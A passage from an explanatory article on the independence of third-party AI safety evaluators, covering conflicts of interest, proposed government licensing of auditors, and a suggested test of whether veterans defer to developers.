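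But Freedman also thinks that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on the large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. METR takes no such revenue, yet it has admitted that its need for good relations affected some of what it published about four companies. Familiarity can also lead an evaluator to accept a developer's assumptions without consciously trying to please the developer.

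Fathom's remedy is for governments to license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act includes this idea, and California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators and let a regulator punish dishonest ones, but it doesn't by itself stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

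The published record has more evidence that close ties to a developer make evaluators competent than that they make them deferential. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after working closely with OpenAI for months the year before. METR, which had known Anthropic since 2023, wrote that the company had understated its acceleration. But published findings are a poor guide to deference, because evaluators don't disclose when they soften or omit a criticism.

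A fairer test would give a veteran evaluator and a newcomer the same model, access and time, and have both submit their complete findings to a third party before the developer sees them. If the veteran found more, that would be evidence of competence. The same veteran might also defer to the developer, and there would be evidence of this if its published report left out serious problems it had recorded privately while the newcomer's did not.
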